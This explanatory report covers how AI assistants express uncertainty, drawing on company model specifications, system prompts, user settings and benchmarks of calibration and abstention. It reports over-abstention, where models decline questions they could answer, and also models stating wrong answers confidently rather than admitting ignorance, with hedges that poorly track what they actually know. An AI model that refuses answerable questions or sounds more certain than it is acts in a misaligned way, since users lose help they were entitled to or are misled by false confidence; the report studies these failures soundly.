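# How default settings and user instructions shape whether AI assistants express uncertainty

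## What it means for an assistant to express uncertainty, and what sets it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one piece at a time. Some of their answers are wrong, and whether the user gets any warning depends on how the assistant words them. The wording depends on what the model knows, how its maker trained it, and what instructions the maker, a software developer or the user has added.

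Suppose a user asks what year the Danish composer Rued Langgaard died. The assistant can answer "1952", "I think it was 1952, but I'm not certain", or "I don't know". The first two replies give the same year but differ in expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds or is stated to be, in words or as a number. The second expresses less confidence because it contains hedges, which are words or phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The third is an abstention, in which the assistant declines to answer on the grounds that it does not know. Langgaard did die in 1952, so if the model would have given that year when pressed, the third reply is also an over-abstention, which means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly.

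Assistants have not always made much use of hedging or declining to answer. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, publisher and date. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined. The models tested are long out of date, but the result shows how poorly an assistant's wording can reflect its accuracy.

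### Expressed confidence and internal confidence

Researchers can use a stated confidence such as "80% sure" directly, but they need a scale to measure confidence expressed in words. They usually ask a second language model to rate how confident each sentence sounds, often called its decisiveness, from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave the rating model examples of hedged sentences, with target scores taken from studies of how decisive people find such language. On short answers, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with those of human annotators.

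That is good agreement about an average reader, but individual readers differ a great deal. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood the word "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The same word also suggests a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are grave. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the confidence in a phrase as a spread of probabilities that readers might take from it, rather than a single value. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as politeness towards a boss. Numbers avoid some of these problems, but a speaker who says "65%" has often rounded, and the same figure from a machine can suggest unsupported precision.

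Internal confidence is how likely a model is to give the same answer again. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get different answers. If a model is asked the Langgaard question twenty times and answers 1952 eighteen times and 1950 twice, its internal confidence in 1952 is about 0.9. Under the definition in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), only contradictions count against an answer, so the replies "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" all agree. A developer can sometimes read the probabilities directly, but the user of a chat product generally has to ask again in a new conversation and compare the answers.

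### Calibration and faithful expression

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If an assistant gives 100 answers, calls each of them "90% sure", and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. With the same knowledge, it could have said "70% sure" each time and been well calibrated.

Calibration describes a set of answers. One wrong answer given as "90% sure" doesn't show that an assistant is poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated assistant should get about one in ten such answers wrong. To measure calibration across answers with different confidence levels, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the assistant above gives another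 100 answers as "60% sure" and gets 55 right, the two gaps are 20 and 5 points and the error is 12.5 points. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found errors as high as 44%.

Low calibration error does not guarantee that an assistant's stated confidence is useful. An assistant that attached "70% sure" to every answer and got 70% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help users decide which answers to check.

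Faithful expression instead requires expressed confidence to match internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If the model, when asked repeatedly, gives each of the 100 "90% sure" answers from the earlier example nine times out of ten, then every "90% sure" faithfully reports its internal confidence, even though 30 of the answers are wrong. This can easily happen when many websites have copied the same mistaken date, because a model that learned from them may give that date almost every time. The reverse also occurs when an assistant says "70% sure" about answers that it never varies and is right 70% of the time, which makes it calibrated but unfaithful.

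*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the faithfulness of a reply with $L$ sentences:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |\mathrm{dec}(s_l) - \mathrm{conf}(s_l)|$$

Here dec is the confidence a sentence expresses and conf is the model's internal confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a reply has two unhedged sentences, each with an expressed confidence of 1.0, but the model's internal confidence is 1.0 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so the reply scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If a hedge lowers the second sentence's expressed confidence to 0.5, the score rises to 0.95, even though the facts in the reply are the same.

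The standard measure, which Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence, because a plain average of such scores would overrate a model that states everything flatly and happens to face questions on which its internal confidence is high. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that expressed confidence runs exactly opposite to internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that 0.5 means the two are unrelated. An assistant that states everything flatly scores 0.5. In May 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* put the leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, so their hedges carried only a little information about what they were unsure of.

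The distinction matters to anyone writing instructions because the two failures call for different remedies. An instruction can ask a model to word its answers according to its internal confidence, but wording alone seems unlikely to correct a false date that the model gives every time.

### Doubts of another kind, and refusals

"When did Johann Strauss die?" has two right answers, 1849 for the father and 1899 for the son. A model might have learned both dates and be uncertain only about which man the user means. Ulmer and colleagues give other examples, such as "she didn't make it", which could be about a race or a vase. The sensible response is to ask which meaning is intended or to answer both readings. Ambiguity also distorts measurements of internal confidence, because twenty replies split between 1849 and 1899 look like low confidence in a fact even though the model has learned both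 dates.

"Uncertainty" here means doubt about the facts and excludes unclear questions and refusals on safety grounds. An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well know how. Since a refusal and an abstention can both start with "I can't", anyone counting abstentions has to sort them by reason.

### The layers that act on an answer

Training determines what a model knows and how it tends to speak. Ulmer and colleagues attribute much of assistants' overconfidence to biases in the training data and to later training for helpfulness. After training, the remaining influences are all text. The product combines instructions and background facts, adds the user's message, and has the model continue from there.

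Much of this text is a system prompt, which the company or developer places before the conversation and the user usually does not see. A style preset is a ready-made tone or personality that the user picks from a menu. Custom instructions are preferences that the user writes once and the product applies to every conversation. Memory consists of facts about the user, or past conversations, that the product stores and feeds back to the model.

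| Layer, in order | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that makes the model | The company; outsiders see what it publishes |
| Company's system prompt | The company that runs the assistant | The company; users usually cannot, unless it publishes the text |
| Developer's system prompt | The developer who builds a product on the model | The developer; users usually cannot |
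| Style preset | The company writes it, the user picks it | The user sees a name and description, seldom the full wording |
| Custom instructions | The user | The user |
| Memory | The product fills it; the user, and sometimes an employer or parent, can limit it | The user, often only in summary |
| Current message | The user | The user |

The default is what the assistant does when neither developer nor user has asked for anything different, so it comes from the first two rows. Few answers involve all seven layers. For example, no outside developer's prompt applies to a question typed into the ordinary ChatGPT app. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface cannot use custom instructions, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* recommends system messages for a similar effect. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* describes how a developer can use such a prompt to set tone,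 level of detail and style, much as ChatGPT's presets do. Companies also have rules about which layer prevails when they conflict.

Tone settings leave the model's knowledge alone. Anthropic's *Output styles*, written for its programming tool Claude Code, states that styles change "how Claude responds, not what Claude knows", and OpenAI likewise tells users that a personality does not alter what ChatGPT can do. So if one model hedges about Langgaard in one product and answers flatly in another, the first place to look is the text around the question. (Web search is an exception, since it can supply the date.)

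### What the main assistants offer now

ChatGPT has the largest set of ready-made styles. According to OpenAI, its "Base style and tone" menu has a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. There is no such control for uncertainty, though a preset may still change how sure an answer sounds. Mistral AI lets users of its Work assistant choose a tone.

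Anthropic, by contrast, is removing Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets and turning users' own styles into skills, which are saved instructions that a user can call up for a particular task, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Google is making a similar change to Gems, which are custom versions of Gemini with their own instructions. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*, reports that Gems in personal accounts became read-only on 17 November 2026 and will disappear on 17 December, with their instructions converted into draft Skills. After either change, a user's request for hedging could stop applying without the user noticing, because Anthropic leaves converted styles switched off until the user enables them, and a draft Skill also needs its owner's attention.

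Custom instructions are therefore the surest place for such a request, and all four companies offer them. OpenAI allows 1,500 characters on its Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide "Instructions for Claude" and further instructions for individual projects. Google's version is called "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* says that instructions for Workspace products such as Docs and Gmail do not sync with those in the Gemini app, so a user who wants doubts flagged in both has to write the request twice.

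Users can also make an assistant express less uncertainty without meaning to. One sample in Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions* tells the assistant to leave out "disclaimers or caveats" unless the question is medical, legal or financial. A model could reasonably take "caveats" to include "I think", even though the instruction seems to be about tidiness. Instructions are also not certain to work. When the feature launched, OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) warned that the model might overlook instructions or apply them where the user had not intended.

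Memory is the hardest of these layers to inspect. ChatGPT's first version, in April 2024, was a list of saved notes. The current version, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced in June 2026, builds a picture of the user in the background from many past chats, and can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user can read and correct a summary, and a "Sources" list may appear under a reply, but neither is complete, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude saves its memory as separate topics, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the user can read, edit or delete every one. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. Gemini can use past chats too, and eligible users can connect other Google apps.

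A user can check whether personal settings are behind a confident answer by asking the same question without them. ChatGPT has an "Unpersonalized" option for temporary chats, which the user must choose before the chat begins. In Claude, the user can pause memory, which stops it from using what it has stored, but custom instructions are a separate setting. Where Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature is available, the user can switch off past chats, instructions and connected apps together for a single conversation, or select "Try without personalization" to regenerate one reply.

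## What companies tell their assistants to do by default

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls these documents model specifications and notes that there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the GPT models in ChatGPT and in its API. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, so the rules take effect before any system prompt or user setting. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, as well as the system prompts for its Claude apps.

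### OpenAI's rule on uncertainty

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, had an entry called "Express uncertainty". The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists it among that version's default behaviours.

OpenAI published the eighth and current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company reorganised the document around five values, including "Be honest and transparent". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

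It is less clear what happened to the "Express uncertainty" section. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to some defaults and the removal of most style guidance but doesn't name the section. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, doesn't name it either. The comparison does show that two older chapter headings, "Seek the truth together" and "Do the best work", are gone, and that OpenAI moved a rule about the side effects of a model's actions from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. The uncertainty rule may have changed level too, so anyone who depends on it should check its label in the October 2026 text.

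The version of 27 October 2025 is a useful baseline because it covers the subject in detail. OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The model should mention its doubt when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should consider how unsure it is and how much damage an error could cause. For example, if it thinks Langgaard probably died in 1952, it could reasonably give the year without a caveat to someone doing a crossword, but it should tell someone ordering a gravestone that the date needs checking.

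OpenAI prefers its models to express uncertainty in everyday words rather than percentages, unless the user asks for percentages or the subject normally uses them, as forecasting does. A model with a leading guess that could well be wrong might write "I think" or "it might be", and a model with no leading guess might write "I don't know". Everyday words make answers easier to read but less precise, because people understand a word like "possible" differently. OpenAI also discourages models from qualifying answers to easy questions or adding stock disclaimers, such as a reminder that the assistant is a language model.

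OpenAI's rule differs from both calibration and faithful expression because it depends on how the doubt affects the user. A model could follow the rule exactly and still lose points for faithful expression, since that measure counts every doubt the model leaves unexpressed, even those that wouldn't matter to anyone. A low faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a model is breaking the rule.

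### How likely an answer must be

The 2025 Spec also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order seems sensible, but a model has to choose its wording before the answer can be checked. If a model gives 1952 a 60% chance of being the right year, the ranking doesn't determine whether it should state the year flatly, hedge or abstain.

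The gap is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that no answer is worth 0, a hedged right answer is worth $a$, and a hedged wrong answer is worth $-b$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it with a hedge is worth $pa - (1-p)b$ on average. This is better than no answer when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

OpenAI's ordering requires only that $a$ and $b$ are positive, so the threshold can be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. If a hedged error does as much harm as a hedged right answer does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the error does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%.

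The choice between hedging and answering flatly is just as open. Both of the invented scoring schemes below follow OpenAI's order.

| Outcome | Cautious scheme | Bold scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −0.5 |

Under the cautious scheme, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 93%, and answer without hedging above that. Under the bold scheme, it should abstain below 33% and answer without hedging above that. Hedging is never the best choice there, because a right answer loses more than half its value when hedged, while hedging a wrong answer reduces the penalty only a little. So two models could both follow the ranking, and one would answer "I think it was 1952" where the other would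 answer "1952".

The advice to consider the damage from an error helps a little, since higher stakes mean a larger $b$ and a higher threshold, but the model must still estimate how much higher. This matters most to people who build products for fields such as medicine or law, who may have a definite view about when a doubtful answer is worse than no answer.

### What can override the rule

OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority, which determines what can set it aside.

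| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Limits on helping with catastrophic harm |
| System | OpenAI's own system messages | Adjustments for a user's age |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the developer | Not giving regulated advice, such as legal advice |
| User | An explicit instruction from the developer or user | Not lying; avoiding factual errors |
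| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or context alone | Expressing uncertainty |

The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec makes expressing uncertainty a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records the same label in an earlier version, which placed "Do not lie" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" at the user level. Context can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a model asked to speak like a realistic pirate may swear, even if the user didn't mention swearing.

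An instruction to "be confident" can work like the pirate request. A user who puts it in custom instructions may be thinking only of tone, but it is enough to override the guideline. The model could then shorten "I think it was 1952" to "It was 1952". The rules against lying and making factual errors would still apply, since only an explicit instruction can override them. A model that has no idea when Langgaard died should therefore say so, because stating a made-up year as fact would break both rules.

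The levels are much less helpful between those two cases. Suppose the model assigns 1952 a 60% chance of being right. "It was 1952" gives the answer the model rates as more likely than not, so it isn't plainly a lie, but the user will probably take it as more certain than that. One could argue that the wording misleads the user and the rule against lying should prevail, or equally that the user asked for confident wording and received it. Two careful people applying the 2025 text could disagree about this answer, so an automated grader's verdict on it deserves some suspicion.

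The instruction "no caveats" is more explicit, but like Mistral AI's sample instruction, it could cover hedges as well as stock disclaimers. OpenAI wants models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Most people who write "no caveats" are presumably tired of boilerplate, and few would want the model to hide a serious doubt about a dose. But because hedging is only a guideline, a model that removed every "probably" would arguably still be following OpenAI's rules.

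A user can avoid the problem with a clearer request, such as "Give me your single best guess without qualification. I know it may be wrong." This explicitly overrides the guideline, and an unqualified answer is unlikely to mislead someone who has just said it may be wrong.

When a developer and a user want different things, the developer has priority. If a shopping assistant's system prompt asks for an authoritative voice and a customer writes "tell me if you're not sure", the model can probably satisfy both by speaking firmly but saying when it doesn't know something. If the system prompt forbids any mention of doubt, the developer's instruction outranks the customer's. A developer can also explicitly override the stronger rules on lying and factual errors, subject to OpenAI's higher-level rules and usage policies. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who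 restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition can have that effect only if users notice the restrictions, and a customer who gets a confident answer usually can't tell that the developer asked for one.

When two messages of equal authority conflict within a conversation, the later one overrides the earlier one. A user who first writes "flag anything you're unsure about" and later writes "just give me the answer" may stop getting those flags for the rest of the chat. Text the user pastes in, such as a document containing the words "answer with complete certainty", has no authority of its own.

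OpenAI also commits that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customisation and personalisation should never override a principle above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the group of principles containing this commitment is unchanged in the October 2026 version. A style preset should therefore not override the rule against lying, but under the 2025 labels, nothing stops it from making the assistant hedge less.

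### What changed in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Judging by its title, the section is about what a model can and cannot do, such as whether it can open a file. This is different from whether a date is correct, but a user who knows that the assistant could not open a file has good reason to distrust its summary of that file.

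The same update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If someone asks what year Langgaard won the Nobel Prize for music, hedging about the year is the wrong response, because no such prize exists. "I think it was 1948" and "I'm not sure which year" would both mislead the user by implying that he won it.

The October revision kept the distinction between the two lowest levels. Mowshowitz describes guidelines as "weak defaults" that context can overcome, while user-level principles need an explicit override. OpenAI also removed most of its instructions about style. The new text leaves many details of style and personality to the user's preferences, and it gives models guidance on using memories and other context to infer those preferences.

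Whether hedging counts as style or as honesty can affect how easily a user's tone removes it. OpenAI treats objectivity as a stronger default than a guideline. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like it to. If OpenAI treats uncertainty the same way, an impatient user who has never mentioned hedging should still see "I think" where it matters. If uncertainty remains a guideline, impatience alone could remove the hedges. A developer can check for this by asking the same questions, ones with uncertain answers, in a neutral and an impatient tone and comparing the hedges.

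The new Spec also has a root-level rule on human oversight that requires a model to accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. The rule concerns decisions by the people responsible for controlling the model, such as an order to stop work. It shows that OpenAI sees a model's confidence as an imperfect sign that it is right, though it doesn't require the model to hedge an answer about a composer.

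### Anthropic's constitution

In a new constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. Being transparent about confidence is close to what this report calls faithful expression, so Anthropic wants both properties.

The main difference from OpenAI's 2025 text is that Anthropic places requests for confidence under honesty, which it treats as close to an absolute rule. Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to or actively deceive them, even with white lies. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic does not label each rule as, for example, a "guideline", so Claude has to judge how a request for confidence fits with being honest.

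Businesses and developers that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls "operators", can give it a persona, restrict it to certain subjects, and widen or narrow what users are allowed to change. Users can make further changes within those limits, for example by asking for blunt feedback. Operators cannot have Claude deceive users in ways that damage the users' interests.

On this reading, "be confident" can remove apologies and filler from Claude's answer, but it shouldn't remove every sign of a real doubt about 1952. An operator who wants no hedges in a product would do better to have Claude decline doubtful questions than answer them with false certainty, which would be dishonest. A user can still have a persuasive essay without a single "perhaps", because Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere statements, and both the user and Claude understand that an essay written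 to order is not a statement of Claude's own views.

The two companies' texts may lead to similar behaviour in ordinary cases, but they differ more clearly when a user hints at wanting certainty. A hint can override OpenAI's 2025 guideline, whereas under Anthropic's constitution it seems to justify changing only the tone. Neither OpenAI's ranking nor the constitution specifies how likely an answer should be to be correct before it is worth giving.

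### Claude's system prompts

A constitution is general, and companies sometimes add narrower instructions to the system prompt. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, so readers can track changes to individual lines. These prompts don't apply to products that developers build with its API.

In its July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the model two instructions about invented facts. When asked about a very obscure person, object or topic, the kind of information unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet, Claude was to answer and then remind the user that it might "hallucinate", or make things up. When it cited articles or books, Claude had to warn the user that it had no search tool or database and might have invented them.

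Anthropic revised both lines for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It extended the reminder to very recent events and research. The second line had allowed Claude to give a doubtful citation with a warning in 2024, but Anthropic now told Claude to avoid naming particular works on niche topics when it could not look them up.

Neither line appeared in the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. In those prompts, Anthropic told Claude to check a user's message for false assumptions if it was uncertain, and to acknowledge that it could not know about events after its training data ended. By November 2025, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 also included a warning against overconfident claims about web search results. Anthropic had added web search to Claude in March 2025, which may explain why the company's attention moved from Claude's memory to its searches.

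The old reminder was crude because it depended on the topic of the question. Claude was supposed to add the same warning to every answer about an obscure fact, whether the answer was reliable or a guess. A user who asked ten questions about a forgotten composer would have seen ten identical warnings, which wouldn't have helped them decide which answers to check. The warning could also be missing where it was needed, since a model can be wrong about a famous person's less famous sister. But it did separate obscure questions from ordinary ones, and errors are probably more common among the obscure ones.

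Claude may still have given such warnings after the line was removed, because training can produce the same behaviour without any prompt. But its removal means that anyone who relied on the reminder had no guarantee it would continue when the model changed.

### How closely models follow the rules

A published rule describes what a company is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The 2025 text contained the same admission.

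OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) included some early results, and in March 2026 the company released a larger test called Model Spec Evals, in which a model grades whether replies to 596 prompts comply with the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. With this many prompts, random variation would account for only about three or four percentage points in either direction, so the improvement is real on this test.

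The test can establish much less about how models express uncertainty, because its 596 prompts cover the whole Spec. If ten of them were about expressing doubt and a model passed nine, its true compliance rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A model could also fail all ten and still score 87% overall, since that score allows roughly 77 failures.

Another weakness of the method is that a grader that sees only one reply can check whether it contains "I think", but not whether the model was unsure. A model that hedges in the right kinds of situation could therefore get full marks even if its hedges have little to do with its internal confidence.

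Outsiders have run similar tests. *SpecEval* (2025) took more than 100 statements from companies' published rules, generated prompts to test them, and used the companies' own models as judges. Across 16 models from six developers, compliance gaps reached 20%. This is a modest standard, since a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own model. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

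The two percentages from Model Spec Evals are also getting old, so neither should be used to describe how ChatGPT behaves today. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Since the test came out, it has released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 and revised the Spec twice.

Product updates can change the default without any change to the Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then a standard ChatGPT model, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Fewer caveats would make answers sound more confident, but less declarative phrasing would make them sound less so, and it's unclear from this description which effect was larger on average. OpenAI attributed the changes to user feedback about tone and flow, but users often can't tell whether a caveat that annoys them is justified.

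Updates don't always reach everyone, either. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also made GPT-6 more concise and less prone to flattery for people on its Free and Go plans and those using ChatGPT without signing in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. Two people with no personal settings could ask ChatGPT the same question on the same day and get different defaults. Anyone comparing how often assistants hedge needs to record the model, plan and date.

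## How often assistants admit ignorance by default, and why they guess

To measure how often an assistant admits ignorance by default, a tester has to ask it some questions with known answers and some without, giving no instructions about uncertainty. The tester then counts the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

The two kinds of question test different things. A model may or may not have learned when Rued Langgaard died, but if asked when he won the Nobel Prize for music, it should recognize that no such prize exists. A tester measuring default behavior has to leave out even a line such as "say so if you don't know", because it can raise the number of abstentions.

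### Why accuracy hides guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so it makes no distinction between a wrong answer and "I don't know". In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its own models on short factual questions, without web search. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) gives the results:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
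|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The guessing model scored slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, and about three in four of its answers were wrong. Just over half of the cautious model's answers were wrong, so it should probably have abstained more often too.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about people, places and other subjects. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave an accurate description of 38.8% of the subjects. Gemma gave false descriptions of 58.7%, compared with 30% for Llama, because Gemma declined fewer than 3% of the questions while Llama declined about 31%.

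Models can also abstain too often. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* treats as a sign of over-abstention. That rate alone doesn't prove it, since a model that knows only half the answers should decline the other half. A tester can check by asking the declined questions again and requiring a best guess. If a model declined 50 questions and then gets 20 of them right, those 20 were over-abstentions, apart from any lucky guesses.

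### Current results on factual questions

The latest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Each question has one short answer. One, for example, asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right.

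If a model gets $c$ answers right and $i$ wrong out of $n$ questions, the two main measures are:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{n-c}$$

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, and an abstention counts as zero. The name "hallucination rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or being partly right. OpenAI's cautious model above would score −4 with a hallucination rate of 33%, while the guessing model would score −51 with a rate of 99%.

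The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models to make clear when they don't know the answer, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Models would probably guess more often without that instruction, so these results don't show purely default behavior. The prompt also tells models to give only the answer, without explanation, which leaves little room for phrases like "I think". The results therefore show how often models decline to answer, but almost nothing about how well they hedge.

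In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked with an asterisk are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
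|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12%* | 9%* | 57%* | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 17%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48%* | 2%* | 50%* | 4% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra, at its max setting, also has a hallucination rate of 50%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score because it gets the most questions right, but when it doesn't get one right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon gets far fewer questions right but almost never gives a wrong answer. Someone who can't check the answers may care most about what share of the answers they receive are wrong. Excluding partly right answers, that share is about 4% for Argon, 7% for Carbon, 13% for Fable 5.2 and 21% for Opus 5.5. These rates should be lower in ordinary use because everyday questions are easier.

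Models have improved a great deal in a year. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

Small changes to a test can change these rates a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's hallucination rate at 15% on the older questions, but a month later the rate was 4% on version 1.1 of the test. The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies, also seems to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at its high setting and 4% at medium. A developer who picks a model for its low rate should use the setting that Artificial Analysis tested.

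### Tests that ask a plain question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a true default because its main tests add no instruction about uncertainty. It combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these ask about things nobody knows, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others are out of date or leave out something essential. For example, a dog owner might give a dose in milligrams per kilogram and ask how much medicine to use without giving the dog's weight.

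The researchers made some of the questions by removing the background from ordinary maths problems. A problem might then consist only of "How many apples does she have left?", and the right response is to point out that the numbers are missing. They counted such responses as abstentions, along with caveats and partial answers, so their rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. They used a small language model to identify abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

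Abstention varied widely with the type of question. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on a medical set that left out facts about the patient. So an assistant that admits when nobody knows a fact may still give a firm diagnosis from an incomplete case history. Larger versions of Llama did hardly better than small ones. The models seldom abstained on questions that did have an answer.

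These models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are obsolete. But the variation between question types is still a good reason to test each type separately.

An assistant can also admit doubt by hedging. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models plain factual questions and converted the wording of each reply to a confidence score. GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 48 percentage points on SimpleQA, a hard question set, and 25 and 29 points on two easier sets.

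They also measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the wording doesn't help tell them apart. GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 and 0.57 on the easier sets. Since "I don't know" counted as zero confidence, the higher SimpleQA score may come mostly from questions the model declined. When it did answer, its default wording seems to have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Adding a request to hedge improved all three scores.

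### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on the kinds of question the public asks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

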